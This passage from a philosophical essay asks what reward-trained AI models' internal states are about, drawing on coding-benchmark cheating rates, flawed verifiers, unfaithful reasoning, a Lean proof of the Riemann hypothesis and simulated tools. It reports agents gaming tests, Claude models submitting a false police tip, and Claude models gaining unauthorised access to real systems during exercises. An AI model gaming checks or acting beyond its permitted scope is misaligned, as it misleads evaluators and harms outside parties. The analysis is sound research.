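Even if a model represents both conditions, D could be about either. Whyte's "any desire" suggests testing this by giving the model different goals, as with the rat and the two doors. One user might want a sorting program to use in a shop. Another might want a faulty program that passes the tests, to show a colleague that the tests need improving. If D means "this program is correct", it should lead the model to submit for the first user and keep editing for the second. If D means "this program will pass the tests", it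 should count in favour of submitting for the second user, but it shouldn't be enough for the first. An experimenter who could find D among the model's activations could switch it on and compare the two cases. The goals would still get their contents from the English words in the prompts.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

More recent models vary widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, with each variant repeated five times. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%, and that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI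 and Anthropic.

These figures can't be compared directly with those from *ImpossibleBench*, where every task was impossible, because Gray Swan used ordinary tasks and also counted it as cheating when an agent crossed a boundary it should have respected. But the low rates show that a model can learn to program very well and still rarely take such shortcuts. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and thinks the details of training, including training aimed at good behaviour, have a large effect. Zhong and colleagues had found in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in their experiment cheated less than an older one.

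A cheating rate doesn't measure what a model's states are about. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood or should have understood that intent. This suits evaluators, who need to know whether a score measures what they meant it to. But questions about content depend on the model's understanding, which could differ between two models with the same cheating rate.

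A low rate also has two possible interpretations. If developers trained the model with a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects cheating, the model's states could be about whether a solution is honest or about whether a monitor would object to it. The rewards would fit the second interpretation better, for the same reason that they fit "the tests will pass" better than "this program is correct".

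### Better verifiers

Real verifiers can have far more errors than the imagined one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected many programs that worked. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

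OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs, so flawed tests were likely to be common among them, and the percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16%) would be flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a feature that the description didn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled the feature from a later version of the software and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model could evidently think about tests it couldn't see, so "the tests will pass" is a realistic content for a state like D.

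Errors in the other direction are common too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. They would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were. Some of these didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers found them badly written.

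METR found far fewer cases where the tests had rejected a correct solution. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which concentrated on problems where rejections were likely. The maintainers were also judging whether to accept a change into the project, so they might have turned down a working program for its style.

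One remedy is to make that decision the standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the coding company Cognition did this. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing down what they would require before accepting a solution. They tested their criteria by trying to get bad solutions past them and by writing unusual but valid solutions to check that these would pass. Cognition reports that FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions at a rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since found serious flaws in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (NeuronFeed, *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*).

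FrontierCode is demanding. One task asks for a new function that prints warnings, to be used for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output was the same, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line. Lu and colleagues report that the same model still had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, when Cognition released the benchmark in June 2026.

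Suppose that developers used a verifier of this quality for training. The imagined attempts show what would happen to the two contents as the errors disappeared:

| Verifier | Wrong but passing | Correct but failing | Reward agrees with "correct" | Reward agrees with "passes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | 930 | 1,000 |
| 80% fewer errors | 8 | 6 | 986 | 1,000 |
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

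A better verifier never makes "correct" fit the rewards better than "passes". Even with a perfect verifier the two fit equally well, because it passes all and only the correct programs. A better verifier does strengthen the case from explanation, since 724 of the 732 programs that passed the improved verifier (99%) would be correct, compared with 95% for the original. It would also give the model fewer rewards for following the tests when they conflict with the specification, the habit that Khursheed and colleagues' training strengthened.

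Changing the standard also changes what D might mean. With a verifier like FrontierCode, D might mean "a maintainer would accept this" or "this meets the criteria that the maintainer wrote down". The first is less definite than "this program is correct", because whether a maintainer would accept a program depends partly on which maintainer it is. When METR showed the maintainers in its study 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they would have accepted only 68% of them.

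More thorough verifiers narrow down what D could mean about the program. Once the tests include lists with repeated numbers, a program that drops the repeats no longer earns a reward, so D can't mean only that the program works for lists without repeats. But more thorough checking doesn't settle whether D is about the program or about the verifier's verdict on it, and it leaves fewer cases in training where the verdict and the program's correctness differ.

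## Verified answers in mathematics

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, but some verifiers in mathematics check each step of a proof, which leaves much less room for error. The subject matter still creates a problem for success semantics, because the theory identifies a belief by the circumstances in which acting on it would succeed, and a mathematical truth holds in all circumstances.

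### One truth condition for every theorem

Suppose a builder has seven brackets with eight holes each. She believes that 7 × 8 = 56, orders 56 bolts, and fills every hole with no bolts left over. Her success depends on the number of brackets, the number of holes and the supplier. It doesn't also depend on 7 × 8 happening to be 56, because 7 × 8 couldn't be anything else.

If her other beliefs are true, nothing more has to hold for her to succeed, so the weakest condition her arithmetical belief could add is one that always holds. The same is true of the belief that there are infinitely many primes and of every other true mathematical belief, so they all get the same truth condition. Choosing the weakest sufficient condition was meant to remove irrelevant details, such as its being Tuesday, but here it also removes their mathematical content.

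The theory does a little better with mistakes. If the builder thinks 7 × 8 = 54, she will be two bolts short whenever her other beliefs are true, so the theory can count her belief as false. But it gives every other mathematical falsehood the same impossible truth condition.

Nanay's probabilities don't help with theorems, because his test compares the chance of success when a proposed content holds with the chance when it doesn't, and a theorem always holds. Rewards have the same limitation. In the group of eight attempts at adding the primes below 20, two succeeded and six failed, but the correct sum was 77 every time. Mellor's theory, as Rumfitt reports it, avoids the problem by covering only contingent beliefs, whose truth depends on how things happen to be.

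### Three repairs

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that a belief that seems to be about mathematics is really about language. On this view, the builder believes that the sentence "7 × 8 = 56" expresses a truth. Whether it does is contingent, since people could have used "56" for a different number. This belief also differs from the belief that the sentence "there are infinitely many primes" expresses a truth. The proposal seems to suit a model that learned mathematics from text and earns rewards for writing the right symbols.

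Hartry Field raised a difficulty for this view. Someone can know what every symbol in a long multiplication means, and how the symbols combine, without knowing the answer. These facts about language are contingent, but together they guarantee that the sentence giving the right answer is true. If contents are just sets of circumstances, she has already ruled out every circumstance in which that sentence is false, so she has nothing left to learn. Stalnaker can reply that she hasn't yet put her separate beliefs together. But she does this by calculating, and his proposal doesn't explain what she gains from it.

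A second repair ties content to use in reasoning. The builder can infer that 56 ÷ 8 = 7 from 7 × 8 = 56, but not just from the fact that there are infinitely many primes. Rumfitt describes two versions that the philosopher Michael Dummett considered. In one, a statement's content lies in what would justify it. For "A or B", that is a justification of A or of B. In the other, the content lies in what follows from the statement. If C follows from A and also from B, then it follows from "A or B".

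The first version has trouble with a witness who saw one of two identical twins but can't tell which. She is justified in saying that it was one or the other, but not in naming either. Dummett assumed that she could in principle get a direct justification, but came to regard this as "very shaky". In the second version, complex statements lead to simpler ones, and the simplest lead to action. Rumfitt objects that even a simple statement leads to action only in combination with desires and other beliefs, whose contents Dummett takes for granted.

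Mistakes are a further problem for the theory. A pupil who always forgets to carry will say that 27 + 15 = 32. If all her inferences help to fix what she means by "+", then she means some operation other than addition, and her answer is correct. Counting only her correct inferences would require already knowing what she means, since that determines which inferences are correct.

The third repair uses the applications of mathematics. An engineer expects at most twelve 40-tonne lorries on a bridge at once, multiplies, and makes it strong enough for 480 tonnes. If she had got 440, the bridge might have collapsed. She uses arithmetic to infer one contingent belief, about the load, from another, about the lorries. Mellor and Bradley's account of "if" fits this well, because it treats a conditional belief as a disposition to infer one thing from another. Different theorems support different inferences,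 so on this account they don't all have the same content.

The steps a model takes in solving a problem can also be a kind of application. When it adds the primes below 20 in order, the running total is 58 just before it adds 19. Suppose that an internal state, T, makes the model continue from 58, both here and in other problems. "The numbers so far add up to 58" is true of some prompts and false of others, and the model's success varies with whether it is true. Success semantics can use this variation, but it still can't distinguish necessarily equivalent contents, such as "the numbers so far add up to 58" and "the numbers so far add up to twice 29".

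Applications also don't settle the exact content of a mathematical belief. If the engineer uses 3.1416 for π, the circumference of a circle 100 metres across comes out less than a millimetre too long. Her bridge will stand either way, so that doesn't show whether she has π in mind or 3.1416. Much of pure mathematics has no application. The third repair is still the most natural for success semantics, because it keeps the connection with action. It could cover unapplied mathematics by building it from concepts that do have applications, such as counting and adding, but the rules for building would have to come from the second repair.

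### What a verifier's approval shows

A reward for mathematics can come from any of three kinds of verifier, and their approval shows different things:

| Verifier | What its approval shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored answer | The model's answer matches the stored one | Faulty reasoning, or a mistake in the stored answer |
| Numerical check | The claim holds in the cases that the program computed | An exception somewhere else |
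| Proof checker such as Lean | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim |

Stored answers are often wrong. For one training experiment in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 problems and kept about 9,000 after removing those with incorrect answers. Training on the removed problems would have rewarded the model for giving the same wrong answers.

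A numerical check can settle a claim about a few numbers, but it can't prove a claim about all whole numbers. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39. A verifier that tried only those forty values would wrongly approve the claim that the formula always gives a prime, since n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Lean is a computer language in which people and AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from what came before. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean's foundations are a form of type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory. Hales cites a 1997 result that set theory can be translated into this kind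 of type theory. A version of the type theory can also be translated into set theory, if the set theory includes extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. According to it, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and would reject only an attempted proof.

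### Right answers by unsound reasoning

When the verifier checks only the final answer, training can strengthen bad reasoning that happens to produce the right one. Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with such rewards, then studied solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They found six kinds of fault. One was coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Another was testing a rule for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring it true for every n. In what they call a "miracle step", the right result appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

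Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but cancelling the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong. So although 16/64 always equals 1/4, a *method* can succeed on some problems and fail on others, and training on varied problems can weaken a bad method. Varied problems help less if the model has memorised the answers. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised many answers from its original training text, but the evidence is only a correlation.

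Larger models sometimes reasoned unsoundly too. The researchers chose 32 problems that the small model had solved only by unsound reasoning. They found such reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both leading models in 2025.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, compared rewards for answers with rewards that also covered the steps. They first fine-tuned a small model on worked solutions to school word problems, in a format that let a program find and check each calculation. These were the results:

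| Training | Correct answers | Correct calculations | Answer agrees with the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Then rewards for answers | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Then rewards for answers and steps | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Answer-only rewards slightly improved the arithmetic in these results, although the paper's abstract says they made it worse. But the model's answers became less consistent with its reasoning. In 38% of solutions, it reached one conclusion in its reasoning and then gave a different answer. In chess, one model's final move matched the top-rated move in its own analysis in 97.8% of positions before training with outcome rewards and in 31.2% afterwards.

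A more direct way to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this at successive points in the text for 40 kinds of reasoning task in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. Training with outcome rewards reduced the reasoning's influence on the answer in 19 of the tasks. By the end of training, the influence was slight in 18 tasks, which suggests the model had reached its answer before it wrote the reasoning. But where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points, the reasoning reliably became more influential. Adding a reward for influential and clear reasoning corrected the problem without reducing accuracy.

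These results matter for success semantics because a state can get content from success only if it contributes to that success. If the model has memorized the answer 77, the running total in its written working may have no effect on the answer, and a reward for 77 doesn't help determine what T represents. The written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether the model calculated the answer, since a model might also do a sound calculation internally and write a poor account of it.

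Training on outcome rewards alone can sometimes teach a model the right steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that this training is efficient if getting some of the steps right makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely. The number of training rounds then grows with the square of the number of steps. Without that advantage, it can grow exponentially.

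Otherwise, developers can supervise the reasoning process. Mang and colleagues trained a second model to score whole solutions from 0 to 10 against a list of criteria written for each problem. Using a strict version of pass@k, they measured the share of AIME 2024 competition problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer through sound reasoning. The share was 26.7% for the model rewarded for its answers and 62.6% for the one rewarded for its whole solutions. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were more detailed.

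The competition has only 30 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the criteria and judged the final solutions, although human checkers found no sign that it favoured either method. Supervising the process gives the intermediate steps their own success conditions, but these come from another verifier, so for each step there is again a choice between "this is correct" and "the verifier will approve this".

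### Which numbers?

Lean doesn't accept miracle steps, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap. What it certifies is that a statement follows from axioms, and this may not settle which numbers the statement is about. The ordinary natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Since the 1930s, logicians have known that the usual axioms of arithmetic are also true of larger collections, called nonstandard models. The argument that such a model exists is short:

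1. Add a new name, c, to the language of arithmetic, along with infinitely many new axioms: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on.
2. Any proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of these axioms. If the last one it uses is c > 1,000, the ordinary numbers satisfy them all, with c as 1,001.
3. No proof can therefore derive a contradiction from the whole list.
4. By a theorem of Gödel's, any list of axioms of this kind that doesn't lead to a contradiction is true of some collection of objects.

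In that collection, all the usual axioms hold, but c is greater than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. Everything that follows from the axioms is true of both collections. A proof checker would therefore approve the same proofs whether "number" meant the ordinary numbers or the larger collection, and a model trained on its verdicts would get the same rewards. Adding axioms doesn't rule out such collections, even if every truth about the ordinary numbers becomes an axiom. The choice of meaning can still matter for statements that the axioms don't settle, since some of these are true of the ordinary numbers and false of a nonstandard model.

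Lean is stronger than the usual axioms of arithmetic. Someone can prove in Lean that anything satisfying its rules for the natural numbers has the same structure as the natural numbers. But that proof is also a derivation from axioms. The argument above applies to set theory too, so there are interpretations of Lean in which Lean's type of natural numbers includes extra members like c.

Applications rule out some other misinterpretations. If the builder took "56" to mean 54, she would run out of bolts. But nobody counting bolts ever reaches c, so success in counting doesn't show that "every number" excludes c.

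A defender of AI can reply that people are in the same position. Teachers correct a finite number of sums, and mathematicians use axioms that have nonstandard models. Defining the numbers as the ones you can reach from 0 in finitely many steps doesn't help, because "finitely many" can be reinterpreted in the same way. Putnam argued in 1980 that neither axioms nor the way people use words can rule out such unintended interpretations. Few people conclude from this that nobody has ever meant the ordinary numbers, so it would be unfair to conclude this only about language models.

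This is a good reply to the charge that models are worse off than people, but it doesn't support the claim that rewards supply mathematical content. If people mean the ordinary numbers, having their proofs and sums checked can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the explanation lies in a grasp of "and so on" that no list of axioms captures. A model would then need a similar grasp, or would have to inherit the meaning of "number" from the people whose text it learned from.

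### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest example of a checked answer in mathematics dates from November 2026. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s and gives another. When s is a real number greater than 1, its value is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all its other zeros have real part ½. This has many consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros, but such a numerical check couldn't exclude an exception further on.

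On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Different people and programs did different parts of the certification.

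According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. Writing the statement involved a possible trap like the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. If that value were 0, a carelessly written Riemann hypothesis would be false merely because of that choice. Mathlib's statement avoids this by excluding s = 1.

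Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them went through 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which Sutherland (2026) lists in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. These axioms make equivalent statements equal, allow a choice from any nonempty collection, and let mathematicians treat related objects as one.

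The checkers could have had faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year. He therefore built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that, assuming the principles of set theory, it can't accept a proof of a false statement. Con-leche also accepted Alpöge's proof.

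The checkers established that the formal statement follows from the axioms. The result would have been the same if someone had replaced the name "riemannZeta" with a meaningless label throughout Mathlib and the proof. The statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis because its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the zeta function, its zeros and the number ½. People had to judge whether the definitions matched, and they did so before the proof existed.

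Some formal statements are harder to check than others. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps the code's 175,187 files and shows that two of them, together with Mathlib's definitions, contain the whole claim. By contrast, Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it.

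That is reasonable evidence, because a slip in a definition often makes a statement false, and a false statement has no valid proof. A successful proof can therefore be some evidence of what a statement means. But a slip can also make a statement easier to prove than the intended one, and a successful proof wouldn't expose that. An approved proof can also be of a different theorem altogether. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 mathematical results in October 2026, and the post reports that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

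If a developer used these checkers as the verifier in training, any valid proof of the hypothesis would earn the reward, whatever ideas it used. On 25 November, Claude and researchers at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. It would have earned the same reward of 1 as the original 17 million lines. Such rewards could teach a model to find proofs, but the formal statement would already have its meaning before the first attempt.

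It is harder to say what the model's internal states are about. Mathlib defines the zeta function in terms of complex numbers, which it builds up in stages from the natural numbers. A model that reliably proves theorems from these definitions must have states that reflect much of this structure. If a state's use in reasoning determines what it is about, that is a strong reason to think that some of these states are about the zeta function. Rewards for valid proofs could strengthen those states. But the definitions determine which proofs are valid, and people wrote the definitions and checked that they were about Riemann's function.

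## Actions with effects outside the computer

In most of the tasks that companies give AI agents, success depends on the state of things in the world and on what the agent does to them, whereas nothing Claude wrote could have made the Riemann hypothesis true or false. Some of the things an agent can change are inside computers. A file is a physical pattern on a particular disk, a process is a program running on a computer, and a server is a physical machine. These are as real as things outside computers, so a coding agent already acts on part of the world.

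Suppose the server agent has to free space on a full disk, and an internal state, F, leads it to delete a folder of old logs. If the logs were taking up the space, the deletion makes room, and a verifier that measures free space gives a reward. If something else was filling the disk, the deletion doesn't help. F can therefore be false, and whether it is depends on what is filling the disk. The success of the base model's prediction about Gödel depended instead on what writers wrote next.

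But most of what people care about is outside files and servers. A customer database in a training sandbox is a real file even if every customer in it is invented, so an agent can learn to update real records correctly without ever dealing with a customer.

### From an internal state to a distant effect

Suppose now that a server is overheating because its fan has broken, and the company asks the agent to get a new one. A state inside the agent, W, makes it choose a certain supplier. The natural interpretation of W is "this supplier has the fan in stock". If all goes well, this is what happens:

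1. W and the goal together lead the model to write a tool call containing the part number and the delivery address.
2. Other software sends the request to the supplier's computer, which adds an order to its database and returns an order number.
3. Someone takes a fan off a shelf, and a courier delivers it.
4. A technician fits the fan, and the server cools down.
5. A verifier checks some result and computes the reward.

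If the verifier read the server's thermometer, the reward would depend on every earlier step. But training needs many attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made about 5.3 million, and no developer is going to buy a fan and wait days for delivery on each attempt. Many training tasks therefore use simulated services. A simulated supplier has a database and returns order numbers, but it has no goods to ship. The verifier checks the database for the right order, so the chain goes from step 2 straight to the reward.

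Other actions get cut short in much the same way:

| Action | Reply from the tool | Effect that matters to the user | What a verifier can check in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a fan | An order number | The new fan cools the server | The database contains the right order |
| Send a message to a technician | "Sent" | The technician reads it and comes | The outbox contains the right message |
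| Measure a liquid's acidity with a laboratory instrument | A number | The number is right for that liquid | The number matches the one the simulator generated |

If the reward defines success, W is about an entry in the simulated supplier's stock table. If W instead meant that there is a fan on a shelf, it would be false in every attempt, including the rewarded ones, and every success in training would be a fluke. If the goal in the prompt defines success, W can be about fans, but then no attempt in training succeeded, because no server received a fan.

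A longer chain is of limited help. If the reward came only after the server had cooled down, every reward would involve a real fan, but it would still involve an order in the database too. Separating the fan from the order requires several routes to the same result. Take another state, N, whose natural interpretation is "this server needs a new fan". It might lead the agent to order one from a website, ask a colleague for a spare or send a robot to the storeroom. The database matters only to the first action and the robot only to the last, but the server and its need for a fan matter to all three. The report, the alarm and the merge narrowed down what S was about in the same way, though the verifier's verdict still accompanies every reward.

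### The brain in a vat and the simulated shop

One version of success semantics starts from sensory inclinations, which are urges directed at the agent's own internal states. It implies that a brain in a vat, fed experiences by a computer, is not wrong about nearly everything, although people usually take it to be.

Suppose that surgeons move Prema's brain into a vat. Their program preserves every connection between the commands her brain sends to her muscles and the sensations it gets back. She still has the state that used to mean that the juice in the fridge tastes like cherries, and it still makes her brain send the commands for reaching and drinking. The program now determines whether the taste follows. The state is therefore true if the program is in a condition that will produce the taste, and false otherwise. Her simplest beliefs are now about the program, and most of them may be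 true.

A model that learns to order goods in a simulated shop is in a similar position to Prema's brain, with tool calls in place of muscle commands and the shop's replies in place of sensations. But the model may have nothing like a sensory inclination, so a reward or a prompted goal has to define its success. Also, Prema's brain used real fridges for years, whereas the model had only read about shops.

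When the company releases the model and connects its tool calls to a real supplier, nothing inside the model changes. What happens to the content of W depends on what fixes it:

| What fixes the content of W | During training | After release, with fixed weights | After retraining on real orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would make actions based on W succeed | The simulator | Real suppliers, at once | Real suppliers |
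| What past rewards selected W for | The simulator | The simulator, indefinitely | Real suppliers, gradually |

Whyte's "would" puts him in the first row. The change is as sudden as it was for Prema, whose states came to be about the program once the surgeons had connected it. Oddly, if the company sent each tool call at random to the simulator or to a real supplier after the model had written it, W's content would vary from one call to the next, even though the model had done the same thing each time.

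The second row fits Dretske's account of desire, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that a state must have been selected for the information it carries. It seems no better, because a model might order fans reliably for a year and W would still be about a table the developers had deleted. Retraining on real orders would change this, but it isn't obvious how many would be enough.

A less specific content avoids both results. W might mean "the service that receives this call can supply the item", which a simulator and a real supplier can each make true in its own way. This seems the most plausible interpretation for an agent that behaves identically with both, and it explains why practice with one prepares the agent for the other. But W then can't represent the difference between them. To represent it, the agent needs another state that affects its behavior. The agent would have a use for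 such a state if training included both kinds of supplier and an unnecessary order lowered the reward only when it cost real money.

### Water and its lookalikes

Even real deliveries can leave open what the agent's state is about. Suppose the agent orders water for rinsing laboratory glassware. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, looks the same and would rinse the glass just as well, so success at this task doesn't show that the agent's state is about ordinary water. A second task, such as using water to calibrate a balance, would help. A litre of heavy water weighs about 11% more than a litre of ordinary water, so the agent would fail if it had the wrong kind.

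Further tasks can therefore make the content more specific, but only as far as the agent's goals depend on the difference. An agent that never needs a chemical test would succeed equally well with the lookalike liquid on Putnam's imaginary planet. On success semantics, its state is about water or anything else that serves the same purposes.

A defender of success semantics could agree with Putnam that contact with actual samples, such as the water in people's own rivers, helps fix content, but then content wouldn't come from success alone. This reply also wouldn't work for a model trained in simulation, because its only contact with either liquid is through what people have written.

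### Language models trained by interaction

The first study of this kind of training for language models used a text-based world. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called GLAM and used it to train a small language model, Flan-T5, in a simulated room containing several objects. At each step the model received a description of what was in view and chose one of six commands, such as "turn left" or "pick up". It was rewarded for completing an instruction, such as going to an object or unlocking a door.

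The model succeeded in 80% of attempts after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version of the same network without most of its earlier training on text still succeeded in less than 20% of attempts after 1.5 million steps. Training with rewards was therefore building on what the model had learned from text.

Carta and colleagues call the result "functional grounding", meaning that a system's internal processing of symbols fits the workings of some environment well enough for the system to predict and control it. They say the environment can be a simulation, even one whose physics differs from ours. Functional grounding is therefore compatible with the vat and doesn't by itself connect the word "door" with doors.

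Carta and colleagues' tests with new words show which parts of the model's vocabulary the rewards could have affected. Replacing the objects' names with real nouns absent from the training tasks, such as "tree", made no difference, and invented names like "faze dax" lowered the success rate by only 13%. They conclude that the model had grounded the words for the room's geometry, such as "in front" and "steps". That is plausible, because success depended on distances and directions. But the model only had to reach the square with the right label, so success didn't depend on what a tree is, and rewards in this room couldn't have made "tree" be about trees.

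Renaming the actions hurt performance much more. When synonyms replaced all the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the model succeeded in 12% of attempts, up from 1% before the training. With everything translated into French, it reached the named object 2% of the time, compared with 30% for choosing commands at random. Flan-T5 could translate simple sentences from French, so if the rewards had worked on a concept of moving forward that the model shared between the two languages, some of the skill should have carried over.

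Carta and colleagues also compared learning from rewards with learning to imitate recorded attempts. These were the success rates for going to an object:

| Training | Familiar objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 82% | 74% |
| Imitating the model trained with rewards | 69% | 70% |
| Imitating a program that always succeeds | 73% | 63% |

Trying things out worked better than copying, even copying a perfect performer. But the margin of error for the imitators was seven or eight points, so the advantage over the first imitator on invented objects could be due to chance.

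Romac (2026) reports in *Grounding LLMs as Autotelic Reinforcement Learning Agents* that models trained this way were sensitive to the format of the prompt, and that training them in more varied contexts made them more robust. In later experiments, models wrote theories about their environment in ordinary language and revised them as they explored, which improved their predictions. Romac still regards functional grounding in the physical and social world as a major challenge.

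Some current agents use real services. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of a report by Anthropic, explains that AI companies normally test web search on the live internet because realistic imitations are hard to build. Some of Anthropic's training environments also have internet access. In these cases, tool calls reach servers that belong to someone else. The score for a search question may still depend only on whether the answer matches a stored one, so an action can have outside effects that don't influence the reward.

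### When the website is real

An agent can also affect something without representing it. For example, a person who leans on a switch in the dark can turn on a light she didn't know about. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

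In one case, a Claude model had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police page about an unsolved homicide, it submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions prohibited actions such as logging in or making purchases, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

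If Anthropic is right, the model treated the form as material for an exercise, and a mock-up would have worked equally well. Park mentions another case, in which an agent couldn't open a practice form and used the real one. An agent whose only goal is to fill in a form succeeds with either. The actions affected real organisations, but the agents could have succeeded without any state that distinguished those organisations from imitations.

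Anthropic examined this distinction more closely in a September 2026 assessment of more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the real internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic at first took such remarks as evidence of what Claude believed, but now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

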